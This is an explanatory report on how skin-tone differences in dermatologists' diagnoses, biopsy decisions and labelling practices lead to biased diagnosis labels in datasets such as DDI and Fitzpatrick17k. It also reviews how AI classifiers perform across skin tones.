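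*Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of doctors or medical students, including both of these. Accuracy was lower on skin of colour in 11 studies, higher in three and not significantly different in two. Ding and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. The studies varied greatly in design and quality, and only three measured misdiagnosis in practice. Counting studies also gives a small quiz the same weight as a large experiment. The count suggests that accuracy is usually lower on skin of colour, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the difference.

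### Biopsy choices and the records they leave

The biopsy decisions in Groh and colleagues' experiment may matter more for AI than the diagnoses do, because a biopsy is often the only chance to correct a wrong label. Dermatologists chose a biopsy in 28% of their responses, and their choice depended on skin tone for four diseases. The P value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if skin tone had no effect.

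| Disease | Dermatologists' choice of biopsy on dark skin | P value | Likely effect on clinic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atopic dermatitis | More often | 0.008 | More diagnoses with a biopsy behind them |
| Pityriasis rosea | More often | 0.015 | More diagnoses with a biopsy behind them |
| Pityriasis rubra pilaris, a rare scaly disease | Less often | 0.033 | More cases left under the wrong name |
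| Cutaneous T-cell lymphoma | Less often | 0.001 | More cancers left under the name of a harmless rash |

The pattern makes sense if doctors order biopsies when they are unsure of a diagnosis or suspect something serious. A dermatologist would then have reason to biopsy eczema they can't identify on dark skin, but not a lymphoma they mistake for eczema, which it can closely resemble.

If this second dermatologist writes "eczema" in the record of a patient with dark skin who has lymphoma, developers who take their labels from clinic records will copy the error, and nothing in the record will reveal it. If they keep only biopsy-confirmed cases, they will remove the wrong label but also lose a case of lymphoma. Their dataset will then contain too few lymphomas on dark skin and, because dermatologists biopsy eczema more readily on dark skin, too many cases of eczema. A model trained on either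 dataset could learn that a scaly patch is less likely to be cancer on dark skin.

Testing a model on biopsy-confirmed images might not reveal the problem, because such collections, including the 656 photographs that Chiu and colleagues used to study contrast, contain only lesions that someone decided to biopsy. The lymphomas that looked most like eczema to clinicians are the least likely to be included, and these may also be difficult for a model. This is a form of verification bias, the distortion that arises when only some cases, chosen unevenly, receive the confirming test.

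The evidence is strongest for the lymphoma. Testing eight diseases makes a chance difference more likely, so a strict correction divides the usual P threshold of 0.05 by eight, and only the lymphoma result meets the new threshold of about 0.006. Primary-care physicians also chose a biopsy for lymphoma less often on dark skin (P = 0.011), though they were 4.4 percentage points more likely to refer patients with dark skin to a dermatologist, who might catch the error. All of these doctors were selecting answers about photographs, and they might decide differently with a patient in the room.

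A second survey had a similar result for cancer. The Hospitalist, a medical news site, reports that Krueger and colleagues showed dermatologists and dermatology residents photographs of ten tumours and ten inflammatory conditions, matched across lighter skin (types I–II) and darker skin (types IV–VI). The 113 who completed the survey were less likely to choose a biopsy for malignant conditions on darker skin. *Does clinical exposure to different skin tones during training improve diagnostic ability?* (Shammoon, Coulson and colleagues, 2025) gives the odds ratio as 0.42. For example, if the doctors chose a biopsy for 80% of the malignant lesions on lighter skin, they would choose one for about 63% of those on darker skin.

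### Biopsies and delays in practice

The extra biopsies for common inflammatory disease also appear in medical records. Ahmed and colleagues analysed the records of 10,008 adults with psoriasis in the University of Pennsylvania's health system, according to ConsultantLive's *Clinical Uncertainty More Likely in Black Patients Seeing Dermatologists for Psoriasis*. Dermatology clinics had biopsied 9.8% of the Black patients and 4.1% of the white patients for psoriasis. After adjustment for social factors and use of health care, the odds of a biopsy were 2.03 times as high for Black patients as for white patients (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 2.65).

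*Racial Disparities in the Diagnosis of Psoriasis* (2022) reviewed the charts of 553 adults at a New Orleans hospital. The adjusted odds of a biopsy were four times as high for patients with skin of colour (2.05 to 7.82). Among patients who arrived without a psoriasis diagnosis, those with skin of colour waited an average of 180 days after their first dermatology visit to get one, compared with 60 days for the others. Any photograph taken during that wait may be labelled with an earlier, wrong diagnosis unless someone corrected the record.

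The researchers had found all these charts by searching for the billing code for psoriasis, but in 20 of them the dermatology department had diagnosed something else at some point. These 20 included 15 of the 286 patients with skin of colour (about 5%) and 5 of the 267 others (about 2%). The numbers are small and do not show which diagnosis was right, but a developer who used the billing code as the label would have had more disputed labels for patients with skin of colour.

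The New Orleans group with skin of colour included Hispanic and Asian patients, some of whom may have had light skin. The disease may also have differed between the groups, since more of the patients with skin of colour had psoriasis on the palms and soles, where it is easy to confuse with eczema. Still, both results are what one would expect if dermatologists were less sure when diagnosing psoriasis on dark skin.

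Extra biopsies could make the psoriasis labels of Black patients more reliable than those of white patients, because pathologists have checked more of them. Neither study can show how many patients with psoriasis were never diagnosed, since both started from people who had the diagnosis in their records. Interviews in *Eczema, acne, and psoriasis in people with skin of colour* suggest that some patients may be missed. British participants said doctors had mistaken their skin disease for scabies, a fungal infection or poor hygiene, and some waited years for the right diagnosis.

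Clinicians sometimes record no diagnosis. Shammoon and colleagues cite a study of skin patients in north-west London in which clinicians entered "unknown" for 4.8% of Indian, Bangladeshi and Pakistani patients, 3.3% of African and Afro-Caribbean patients and 0.09% of white British and Irish patients. Developers who discard images without a diagnosis would lose a larger share of patients from the first two groups, and the patients lost would probably be those who were hardest to diagnose.

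### Diseases that clinicians recognise better on dark skin

Ding and colleagues list several exceptions to the usual pattern, including tinea versicolor, a yeast infection that makes patches of skin paler or darker than their surroundings. Some studies found that doctors or students recognised it better on skin of colour, probably because the change in pigment is greater there.

Tinea capitis, or ringworm of the scalp, needs a different explanation. In Krefting and colleagues' study, dermatologists recognised it in 91.8% of answers for skin of colour and 73.3% for light skin, and they were more certain on skin of colour. The infection is more common in people of colour, so the dermatologists may have been expecting it in those cases.

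Lupus is a less certain exception. Ding and colleagues say that diagnostic accuracy for lupus was similar or higher on skin of colour, but their summary table includes a study in which doctors did worse there. Ahmad, Ghanem and colleagues (2024) found in *Skin colour and disease diagnosis* that 73.5% of 653 medical students in Kuwait recognised the facial rash of lupus on light skin and 55.0% on skin of colour. They warn that the photograph of skin of colour barely showed one side of the face.

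Even for a single disease, whether people recognise it better on light or dark skin can depend on the images used and who is tested. The dermatologists in Groh and colleagues' study had trouble with eczema on dark skin, whereas the podiatry students in *‘I Didn't Know, I Definitely Guessed.’* recognised eczema best on dark skin. The same students did worst with psoriasis on dark skin.

Expecting a disease helps a doctor to find it, but also leads to overdiagnosis. Let $D$ be ringworm of the scalp and $x$ what the doctor sees. By Bayes' rule,

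$$\frac{P(D \mid x)}{P(\text{not } D \mid x)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(x \mid D)}{P(x \mid \text{not } D)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds that the doctor assumes before looking, and the second is the strength of the visual evidence. A doctor who expects ringworm in one scaly scalp out of ten starts from odds of 1 to 9, so the signs must be more than nine times as likely with ringworm as without it for ringworm to be the more likely diagnosis. A doctor who expects it in half of all scaly scalps needs only slight evidence. That doctor will miss fewer cases of ringworm but will also misdiagnose more cases of eczema and psoriasis as ringworm.

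A doctor can reasonably expect to see ringworm often if it is that common among their patients. But an expectation based on a stereotype, or on experience with another population, leads to false diagnoses of ringworm concentrated in one group.

A doctor's overuse of a familiar diagnosis can easily go unnoticed in a quiz. A doctor who answered "ringworm" for every scaly scalp on dark skin would score 100% on the ringworm picture, and the habit would show up only on pictures of other scalp diseases on dark skin. Groh and colleagues' data suggest that doctors overuse familiar diagnoses. "Atopic dermatitis" made up 14% of all first answers, although only 31 of the 364 images, or about 9%, showed it. The 14% covers all skin tones, so it does not show whether the habit was stronger on dark skin.

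### Too little exposure

Ding and colleagues give three possible reasons for lower accuracy on dark skin: doctors see too few cases, the diseases are harder to see, or the diagnostic rules suit only light skin. None of their 16 studies took place where most patients have skin of colour, so the three reasons are hard to separate.

Teaching materials contain few images of darker skin. Krefting and colleagues cite an analysis of common US dermatology textbooks in which 4–19% of the illustrations showed people of colour. In one well-known German textbook the share was about 4%, and in another 0.54%. Stanford HAI's *AI Shows Dermatology Educational Materials Often Lack Darker Skin Tones* (2023) describes software that estimates the skin tone of pictures in textbooks, lecture slides and articles. The software's developers found brown or black skin in about one image in ten. *Representation of Psoriasis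 on the Web for Patients With Skin of Color* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 2,000 online images of psoriasis and also found far too few of darker skin.

Some results suggest that diagnostic accuracy depends partly on which patients a clinician usually sees. In Groh and colleagues' experiment, primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were seven percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. For dermatologists, the mix of patients made no significant difference.

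Shammoon and colleagues tested the idea more directly by giving a quiz to 411 people, who were either final-year medical students in Dundee and London or doctors who had qualified abroad. The quiz showed 11 conditions, each once on white skin and once on skin of colour, with a short description of the patient. For each condition, participants scored +1 if they were right only on white skin, −1 if they were right only on skin of colour, and 0 otherwise. The total averaged 0.40 for the 187 people who had mostly seen white patients and 0.46 for the 224 who had mostly seen non-white patients. Both groups therefore made slightly more errors on skin of colour, about one extra for every 25 pairs of cases.

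Shammoon and colleagues conclude that contact with patients is not enough to close the gap. Their data support that, but contact might still narrow it. The difference between the groups was −0.06 (standard error 0.17), with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.39 to 0.27. A reduction of 0.27 would remove more than half of the gap among people who had mostly seen white patients. "Non-white" is also a broad category. Only 41 participants had mostly seen Black patients, and many of the others may have seen mainly lighter brown skin.

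Better teaching might do more than contact alone. Ding and colleagues describe a medical school that greatly increased its share of images of skin of colour between 2019 and 2025. Its students then did significantly better on skin of colour than on light skin. Krefting and colleagues recommend special courses, but only seven of their dermatologists had taken one. Those seven were right 55.7% of the time on skin of colour, compared with 51.9% for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

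### Intrinsic visual difficulty

Melanin hides redness, which could explain the results for many diseases. In the German test, large gaps appeared for ringworm of the body, psoriasis and acne, which are all red on light skin. The gap was smaller for shingles (97.9% and 86.3%), perhaps because its rash forms a band on one side of the body that is recognisable whatever its colour.

The German dermatologists recognised melanonychia, a dark streak in the nail, in 96.7% of answers for light skin but 75.5% for skin of colour. Neither hidden redness nor expectation explains this gap, because melanonychia involves no redness and is more common in people of colour. Krefting and colleagues suggest the cause is lack of practice, since their participants estimated that only about 5% of their patients had skin of colour.

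The AI system in Groh and colleagues' experiment provides stronger evidence that visual difficulty is not the whole cause. They trained it on 31,219 images chosen to include varied skin tones. On the eight main diseases, it was right for 58% of the images of dark skin and 56% of those of light skin. Its task was easier than the doctors', because it chose from nine answers rather than hundreds. But if photographs of dark skin had contained much less information about the disease, the system should have done worse on them too.

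Tests that use only pictures may exaggerate the errors in clinic records, because doctors in a clinic can also examine the patient, but not the errors in labels that annotators assign from photographs. Some doctors who had trained abroad told Shammoon and colleagues that, with darker skin, they would normally feel the rash or check vital signs.

### Diagnostic criteria built on light skin

Doctors and researchers often diagnose eczema with a checklist, and the UK Working Party criteria are among the most widely used. They require itchy skin and at least three of five other features: visible eczema in the skin creases, a history of eczema there, generally dry skin, a history of asthma or hay fever, and onset before age two. Because two of the five depend on the creases, a child whose eczema has appeared only on the outer side of the limbs, as it often does in African patients, must have all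 three other features to meet the criteria.

In *A descriptive account of the clinical criteria of atopic dermatitis*, Sibanyoni, Zulu and colleagues applied four checklists to 128 Black children in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, whom dermatologists had already diagnosed with eczema. Eczema on the outer limbs was prominent among these children.

| Checklist | Children who met it |
|---|---|
| Hanifin and Rajka | 85.2% |
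| Japanese Dermatological Association | 70.3% |
| ISAAC, from an international study of childhood allergies | 57.0% |
| UK Working Party | 50.8% |

If a dataset's labels came from the UK criteria, about half of these children would be labelled as not having eczema, even though the same checklist was used for everyone. The Hanifin and Rajka list identified the most cases partly because it includes many more features, but a longer list can also wrongly classify more children as having eczema. Sibanyoni and colleagues could not measure that error because every child in their study had the diagnosis. They also had no light-skinned children for comparison.

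Skin colour may not be the main reason for such failures. Lunjani and colleagues cite an earlier community study in South Africa in which the UK criteria also predicted eczema poorly. According to *Atopic dermatitis in Tunisian schoolchildren*, Chalmers and colleagues attributed the poor results to translation and cultural differences. They suggested that visible eczema in the creases might alone be a useful sign for comparing countries. If that is right, the problem was more with the questions about the patient's history than with what the examiners could see. The KwaZulu-Natal results instead suggest a problem with the position of the rash, and the two populations may simply have differed.

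Doctors can also learn an informal rule that suits only light skin. Ahmad and colleagues compared students in different years of the same medical course in Kuwait, using one multiple-choice question for each disease on light skin (types I–III) and one on skin of colour (types IV–VI):

| Disease and skin | Correct, second-year students | Correct, seventh-year students |
|---|---|---|
| Lyme rash, light skin | 48.1% | 89.6% |
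| Lyme rash, skin of colour | 22.8% | 16.9% |
| Eczema, light skin | 36.4% | 64.9% |
| Eczema, skin of colour | 48.8% | 36.4% |
| Psoriasis, light skin | 39.5% | 87.0% |
| Psoriasis, skin of colour | 45.7% | 87.0% |

The older students were much better at recognising eczema on light skin but worse at recognising it on skin of colour. We would expect this if they had learned to look for red patches and to reject eczema when they saw none. Lack of exposure alone would more likely have left their accuracy on skin of colour unchanged. The psoriasis results show that the problem is avoidable, at least for some pictures. However, the study compared different students rather than following the same ones over time, and each figure depends on a single photograph.

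Of the three explanations, the patterns doctors learn from light skin account for the most. They explain why more training can widen a gap and why contact with patients may not close it. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, which helps explain which diseases are affected, and the shortage of pictures of dark skin helps explain why doctors learn such narrow patterns.

### Diagnoses made with AI help

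AI could in principle supply the experience that doctors lack. Suggestions from Groh and colleagues' system raised dermatologists' first-choice accuracy on the eight main diseases from 27% to 36%, and primary-care physicians' from 13% to 22%. But the primary-care physicians improved more on light skin, which widened the gap between their accuracy on light and dark skin by five percentage points. The study found no significant widening among dermatologists.

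The system was about equally accurate on both skin tones, so the extra gap must have come from how the doctors used its suggestions. Groh and colleagues think primary-care physicians may not know which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. In Northwestern University's *New study suggests racial bias exists in photo based diagnosis* (2024), Groh adds that specialists weigh the advice against their extensive knowledge, while primary-care physicians tend to accept it when it matches a pattern they know. Primary-care physicians would then be more likely to accept a correct suggestion of Lyme disease when the rash is a red bull's-eye than when it is a faint brown oval. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the system was much weaker than current ones.

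Diagnoses that doctors make with AI help also enter clinic records, which can later supply training labels. Even fair suggestions can widen the accuracy gap between skin tones in those records. Some of the AI's errors will enter them too. When the AI's suggestion and all three of a doctor's own answers were wrong, dermatologists adopted the suggestion as their first choice in 10% of cases and primary-care physicians in 14%. A developer who trained a new model on those records would be treating the old model's mistakes as doctors' diagnoses.

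## How datasets get their diagnosis labels

A model learns a clinician's error only after someone records it as a label. Skin tone affects the four main sources of diagnosis labels differently because they differ in who makes the diagnosis and what that person can see.

| Source | Who decides | What they see | Where skin tone enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | A pathologist, after a clinician has chosen to take a sample | Stained slices of skin under a microscope | Mainly in the choice of whom to biopsy |
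| Clinic record | The treating doctor | The patient, their history and any test results | In the doctor's accuracy and in delays before the right diagnosis |
| Photo panel | Several clinicians | A photograph, sometimes with a few facts about the patient | In faint signs and unfamiliar patterns |
| Atlas or web caption | The doctor or editor who wrote the caption | Often unknown | In the original diagnosis and the choice of pictures |

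Many datasets mix these sources. In *A dataset of skin lesion images collected in Argentina*, every malignant label comes from pathology, but a benign label may come from a biopsy, the treating dermatologist or a group of professionals. Pathologists confirmed the diagnosis for 58% of the lesions, compared with 58% of images in PAD-UFES-20 and 53% in HAM10000, two widely used collections. If a dataset labels a lesion malignant only after a biopsy, a cancer that nobody biopsied will be either labeled benign or left out.

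### Biopsies and unequal selection

Suppose clinicians see 1,000 suspicious lesions on light skin and 1,000 on dark skin, with 100 cancers in each group. They biopsy 90 of the cancers on light skin but only 60 on dark skin, where more of the cancers look harmless to them. A model then detects 80% of the biopsied cancers but only 30% of the others, which it also tends to classify as harmless.

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
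|---|---|---|
| Cancers biopsied | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Benign lesions biopsied | 270 of 900 | 180 of 900 |
| Share of cancers among biopsied lesions | 25% | 25% |
| Model's sensitivity on biopsied lesions | 80% | 80% |
| Model's true sensitivity | 75% | 60% |

A developer who tested the model only on biopsied lesions would find no difference between the groups. In general, if clinicians biopsy a share $v$ of a group's cancers, and the model's sensitivity is $s_b$ for those cancers and $s_n$ for the rest, its true sensitivity is

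$$s = v\,s_b + (1-v)\,s_n.$$

Under verification bias, the developer can learn only $s_b$ from the biopsied cases. The developer would also need $v$ and $s_n$, but both depend on cancers that nobody has identified.

Keeping lesions without a biopsy in the dataset as "benign" mislabels a larger share of them on dark skin, where 40 of 760 are cancers (5.3%), than on light skin, where 10 of 640 are (1.6%). When the model correctly flags 12 of the cancers on dark skin and three of those on light skin, the test counts all 15 as false alarms.

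The numbers are invented. Real biopsy rates can be higher for either darker or lighter skin, as Groh and colleagues found for lymphoma and eczema in their 2024 experiment.

Selecting lesions that were biopsied also means that the benign ones in a dataset look more dangerous than benign lesions usually do. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021) note in *Disparities in Dermatology AI* that doctors do not regularly biopsy benign lesions, so a collection of biopsied lesions contains a disproportionate number of ambiguous ones. A model will probably raise more false alarms on such a collection than on ordinary moles.

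### The limits of pathology

A pathologist looks at the tissue directly, so melanin does not hide inflammation as it does in a photograph. That makes pathology a much better reference standard than a panel reviewing photos for most questions about skin tone. But pathologists often can't distinguish eczema from contact allergies and several other rashes by biopsy alone, because all of them cause swelling between the cells of the epidermis (spongiosis).

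Pathologists also disagree about growths. In *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) compared 187 US pathologists' interpretations of mole and melanoma slides with the consensus of an expert panel. Agreement was 92% for the most harmless class and 72% for the most advanced melanomas, but between 25% and 43% for the three classes in between, which run from moderately abnormal moles to early invasive melanoma.

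Adamson and Welch (2019) argue in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* that early cancer has no true gold standard. A pathologist diagnoses cancer from how cells look at one moment. It matters to the patient whether the growth would have spread, but nobody can find out after a surgeon has removed it. Some growths that pathologists call cancer would never have caused harm. A model trained on pathologists' labels learns to find these too, and could find many more of them than doctors do now.

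The argument is strongest for borderline growths and much weaker for advanced cancers, where pathologists mostly agree and the danger is clear. It could still matter for comparisons between skin tones. If doctors check and remove more moles from patients with light skin, they will also find more harmless "melanomas" in that group. The "malignant" labels would then make dangerous disease look more common on light skin than it is, while missed biopsies make it look rarer on dark skin. Adamson and Welch suggest a third category for growths on which a diverse group of pathologists disagrees, so a model could learn which cases are uncertain.

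Most datasets require a single label for each case, even when the diagnosis is a close call. Daneshjou and colleagues describe how a dermatologist and a skin pathologist turned pathology reports into the labels "benign" and "malignant". They labeled one unusual mole-like growth "malignant" because a stain showed that its cells had lost a protein called p16. That decision may well have been right, but the label does not show how close it was.

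### Clinic records

A treating doctor can examine the patient and see them again in a month, but labels taken from clinic records often reflect only the first visit. In *Lux DermAI* (2026), medical students photographed patients during consultations at a university hospital in Pernambuco, Brazil. Each picture comes with the attending dermatologist's preliminary diagnosis, the patient's age, gender and Fitzpatrick type, and the location of the lesion.

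A doctor may change a preliminary diagnosis when a cream fails or a test result arrives, but the photograph keeps its old label unless someone corrects it. This matters more for patients who wait longer for the right diagnosis, as those with skin of colour did in the New Orleans psoriasis study. Developers could reduce the problem by using the last diagnosis in the record instead of the first, but this doesn't help when patients stop coming back before their diagnosis is corrected.

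Recording the skin type, as the Brazilian team did, at least makes it possible to check later for differences between groups. Recording where each label came from would help as much. Without that record, a developer can't tell whether a label of "eczema" is based on a pathologist's examination of the skin, the patient's improvement with a cream, or a doctor's reasonable guess.

### Photo panels and the DDI study

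Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, compared labels based on photographs with biopsy results. Their Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) dataset has 656 photographs of lesions that doctors at Stanford had biopsied. Of these, 208 show light skin, 207 dark skin and 241 skin tones in between. Three dermatologists judged from the photographs whether each lesion was malignant, and their majority vote became the label.

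The team built the two outer groups, light skin and dark skin, to be comparable. According to Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), the team searched for biopsied lesions in patients who described themselves as Black. They matched each patient with a light-skinned patient who had the same diagnosis and gender, was within ten years of the same age and was diagnosed within the same three-year period. If there was no such patient, they accepted a similar diagnosis, such as another type of non-melanoma skin cancer. As a result, the two groups have almost the same number of cancers (49 on light skin and 48 on dark skin), but the kinds of cancer differ.

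The 2022 preprint reports the panel's sensitivity as 0.72 on light skin and 0.59 on dark skin in its text, but as 0.84 and 0.40 in a supplementary table. The table must be closer to the truth, because the panel had a sensitivity of 0.93 on the 42 common cancers on light skin, which means it found 39 of them. A sensitivity of 0.72 would mean it found only about 35 of all 49 cancers on light skin. The preprint's very small P value also fits the table but not the text.

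The correction changes what one can conclude. With 0.72 and 0.59, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −0.06 to 0.32, so chance could explain it. With 0.84 and 0.40 it runs from about 0.27 to 0.61. The table's rates imply these counts, where "common" excludes diseases that affect fewer than one person in 10,000:

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Common cancers that the panel found | 39 of 42 (93%) | 10 of 16 (62%) |
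| Uncommon cancers that the panel found | 2 of 7 (29%) | 9 of 32 (28%) |
| All cancers that the panel found | 41 of 49 (84%) | 19 of 48 (40%) |
| Benign lesions that the panel called malignant | 40% | 21% |

Much of the overall gap comes from the mix of diseases. Two thirds of the cancers on dark skin were uncommon, compared with one in seven on light skin, and the panel missed most uncommon cancers in both groups. If uncommon cancers had made up the same share on dark skin as on light skin, the panel would have found about 58% of the cancers on dark skin instead of 40%, and the gap would have shrunk from 44 percentage points to 26.

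A real difference probably remains among the common cancers, but its size is very uncertain (roughly 5 to 55 points) because only 16 of them were on dark skin. When lesions from common diseases are ranked by how many of the three dermatologists voted "malignant", the area under the curve is 0.80 on light skin and 0.81 on dark skin. The votes separated cancers from benign lesions about equally well in both groups, so poor visibility may not be the main reason for the difference. The dermatologists voted "malignant" less readily on dark skin, so they missed more cancers there and mistook fewer benign lesions for cancer.

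This habit might be sensible in a clinic, because skin cancer is rarer in people with dark skin. In DDI, however, cancers made up just under a quarter of the lesions in each group. A developer who had only the panel's labels would count about 105 malignant lesions on light skin and 52 on dark skin, although the counts from pathology were 49 and 48. A model trained on those labels could learn that a lesion on dark skin is half as likely to be cancer as one on light skin.

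Clinicians had examined all of these patients in person and judged their lesions worth a biopsy, including the 29 cancers on dark skin that the panel called benign. The same clinics also biopsied 485 benign lesions, so a decision to biopsy does not establish that a lesion is cancer. But a developer who relied on the panel would have discarded the clinicians' concern about those 29 lesions.

### AI models on the same photographs

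DDI became well known for the tests of three AI classifiers that Daneshjou and colleagues ran in 2022. The classifiers' reported areas under the curve were about 0.9 on their own test images, but they scored between 0.56 and 0.67 on DDI. One of them, DeepDerm, found 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. According to the abstract of the version published in *Science Advances* (2022), further training on DDI images closed the gap between light and dark skin, but each test of that training used a fifth of the images and so contained only about ten cancers on dark skin.

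These results are mainly of historical interest, but newer models have had trouble with DDI too. Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave all 656 photographs to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro early in 2026 and asked each for its three most likely diagnoses. A response scored three points if the correct diagnosis came first, two if second, one if third and none otherwise. For cancers, Gemini averaged 2.10 points on light skin and 0.65 on dark skin, while ChatGPT averaged 1.37 and 0.69. Adding the correct skin type to the prompt made no significant difference.

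Gemini's gap is large, but this scoring is especially sensitive to the mix of diseases. A model earned points only if it named the specific cancer, and most of the cancers on dark skin were uncommon. Bhagwat and colleagues did not separate common from uncommon diseases by skin tone, so their result does not show how much of the gap is due to skin tone itself. Both companies have since released newer models.

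Gemini included at least one cancer among its three suggestions for 77% of the benign lesions, and ChatGPT did so for 57%. These false alarms also need careful interpretation. A doctor had judged each lesion worth a biopsy, so these lesions were harder to dismiss than most harmless spots.

In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested four image models. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on malignant lesions and its accuracy on benign ones, and found gaps of 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst skin-tone groups. The worst group was the lightest for one model and the darkest for another. The researchers concluded that the effect of skin tone is small and has no consistent direction.

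Their test groups had only 55 to 77 images, and the difference between the best and worst of three groups can't be negative, so random variation doesn't average out to zero. If each group had 15 malignant and 50 benign images, and a model had a 65% chance of classifying each image correctly, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.12. The measured gaps are therefore compatible with either no effect of skin tone or a fairly large one. Kunwor and colleagues also treat DDI as matched by disease, but its counts of uncommon cancers contradict this.

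Most studies that use DDI have this problem of small samples. *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026) tested its method on 131 images at a time, of which 41 showed dark skin. About ten of those 41 would be cancers, so detecting one more would raise the sensitivity for dark skin by about ten percentage points. The paper calls for more biopsy-confirmed collections with accurate skin-tone labels. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* tested phone apps on 102 DDI images, but had to leave out one popular app because it asks for the patient's age and symptoms, which DDI does not include.

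### Turning several opinions into one label

A majority vote can widen a gap between groups. If each of three dermatologists independently misses a cancer with probability $q$, the majority misses it with probability

$$q^2(3-2q).$$

Suppose three dermatologists label each image by majority vote, and their errors are independent. If each one misses 30% of cancers on light skin and 60% on dark skin, the panel misses 22% and 65%. The gap between groups grows from 30 points to 43 because voting reduces errors that a minority makes and reinforces errors that most people make. Real dermatologists have similar training and look at the same picture, so their errors are not independent, and an actual panel changes each rate less than in this example.

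Rashes are harder to put to a vote, because a dermatologist may have several diagnoses in mind. Some developers use a method called inverse rank normalisation. A dermatologist's first choice gets a weight of 1, the second ½ and the third ⅓. The developer scales each person's weights to add up to 1 and then averages them across the panel. Suppose three dermatologists see a violet rash on dark skin:

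| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist A | Eczema | Psoriasis |
| Dermatologist B | Eczema | Lichen planus |
| Dermatologist C | Lichen planus | Eczema |

Each first choice counts for ⅔ and each second choice for ⅓, so eczema gets 56% of the weight, lichen planus 33% and psoriasis 11%. If the dataset keeps only the top answer, this rash looks as certain as one that all three confidently called eczema.

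The Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN) dataset keeps more of the dermatologists' judgments. Ward, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*. People in the United States who searched for skin problems saw an advertisement inviting them to upload photographs and answer questions about their symptoms. For each case, up to three dermatologists listed the conditions they thought possible and rated their confidence in each. The dataset includes these lists and a combined set of weights. Dermatologists also estimated Fitzpatrick skin type from the photographs, and other annotators estimated skin tone on the Monk scale.

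SCIN contains many early and mild rashes that never reach a clinic, an advantage over collections of biopsied lesions. But nobody examined the patients or took a biopsy, so even a unanimous diagnosis may be wrong. Using SCIN to compare a model's accuracy across skin tones therefore measures its agreement with dermatologists who may themselves have been less accurate on dark skin.

The same limitation applies to Kunwor and colleagues' conclusion about disease. Their cancer-trained model had a balanced accuracy of 0.62 on images like those in its training data and 0.21 on SCIN, and they attribute the drop to unfamiliar diseases. Noisier labels could explain some of the drop, but not all of it, since a model trained on a wider range of skin disease reached 0.36 when scored against the same labels.

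Dermatologists often disagree even when they have some patient history. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2020) at Google used rotating panels of three dermatologists to label 963 cases. Six other dermatologists gave the panel's diagnosis as their first choice 63% of the time. This figure doesn't show how often the individual dermatologist was wrong and how often the panel was.

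In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023, revised 2025), Stutz and colleagues examined what happens when developers keep such uncertainty. They treated the dermatologists' lists as evidence about the probability of each condition. They then drew many plausible sets of probabilities, scored the model against each set and averaged the results. A large part of their dermatology dataset had uncertain labels, and the usual method of scoring against a single answer had made the models look considerably better than they were. Accuracy could change by several percentage points depending on which plausible set of labels was used, which is often as large as the gap between models.

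This method accounts for doubt that the dermatologists express by listing several conditions or by disagreeing, but it can't correct an error they all share. If all three confidently misdiagnose a lymphoma on dark skin as eczema, the method will assign eczema a high probability, just as a majority vote would.

Breakdowns of panel agreement by skin tone are hard to find and would be hard to interpret. Panel members might disagree more on dark skin because redness looks fainter, but a shared reluctance to diagnose cancer on dark skin would make them agree more, because they would all answer "benign". A developer could therefore mistake high agreement on dark skin for accuracy. Only an independent reference standard, such as a biopsy or the later course of the disease, can show whether the agreed diagnosis is correct.

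Panels that label visible signs face the same choices. In *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024), four dermatologists independently marked the signs of this cancer on 204 magnified images. The researchers combined their answers into one set of labels and examined how the choice of combined labels affected an AI tool's performance.

### Atlas captions and Fitzpatrick17k

The easiest labels to get come from pictures that already have captions. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology* (2021), Groh, Soenksen and colleagues introduced Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 photographs from two online atlases. The captions supplied 114 different diagnoses, and annotators judged Fitzpatrick skin type from the images. About 2,200 of the photographs show dark skin, and about 7,800 show light skin.

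The diagnosis in a caption may come from a biopsy, a blood test or one doctor's opinion, and the dataset doesn't record which. Editors also tend to choose typical examples for teaching. If they think of typical eczema as red, the dataset will lack the less obvious forms on dark skin, even if every caption is accurate.

For the 2021 paper, dermatologists checked the labels on a random sample of 504 photographs. They considered 69% diagnostic of the condition in the caption and 3.4% mislabelled. Most of the rest fitted the label, but confirming it would have required further tests.

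A later audit, *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025), gave a much higher figure, classing 32% of the labels as errors. It used an online platform to recruit 933 people with some medical knowledge, who looked at the photographs and captions. Several people judged whether each image's label was clearly wrong, and a statistical model combined their answers, giving more weight to people who seemed more reliable. The audit also found that 21% of the images were near-duplicates of others and that 4% did not belong in the collection, such as pictures of laboratory equipment.

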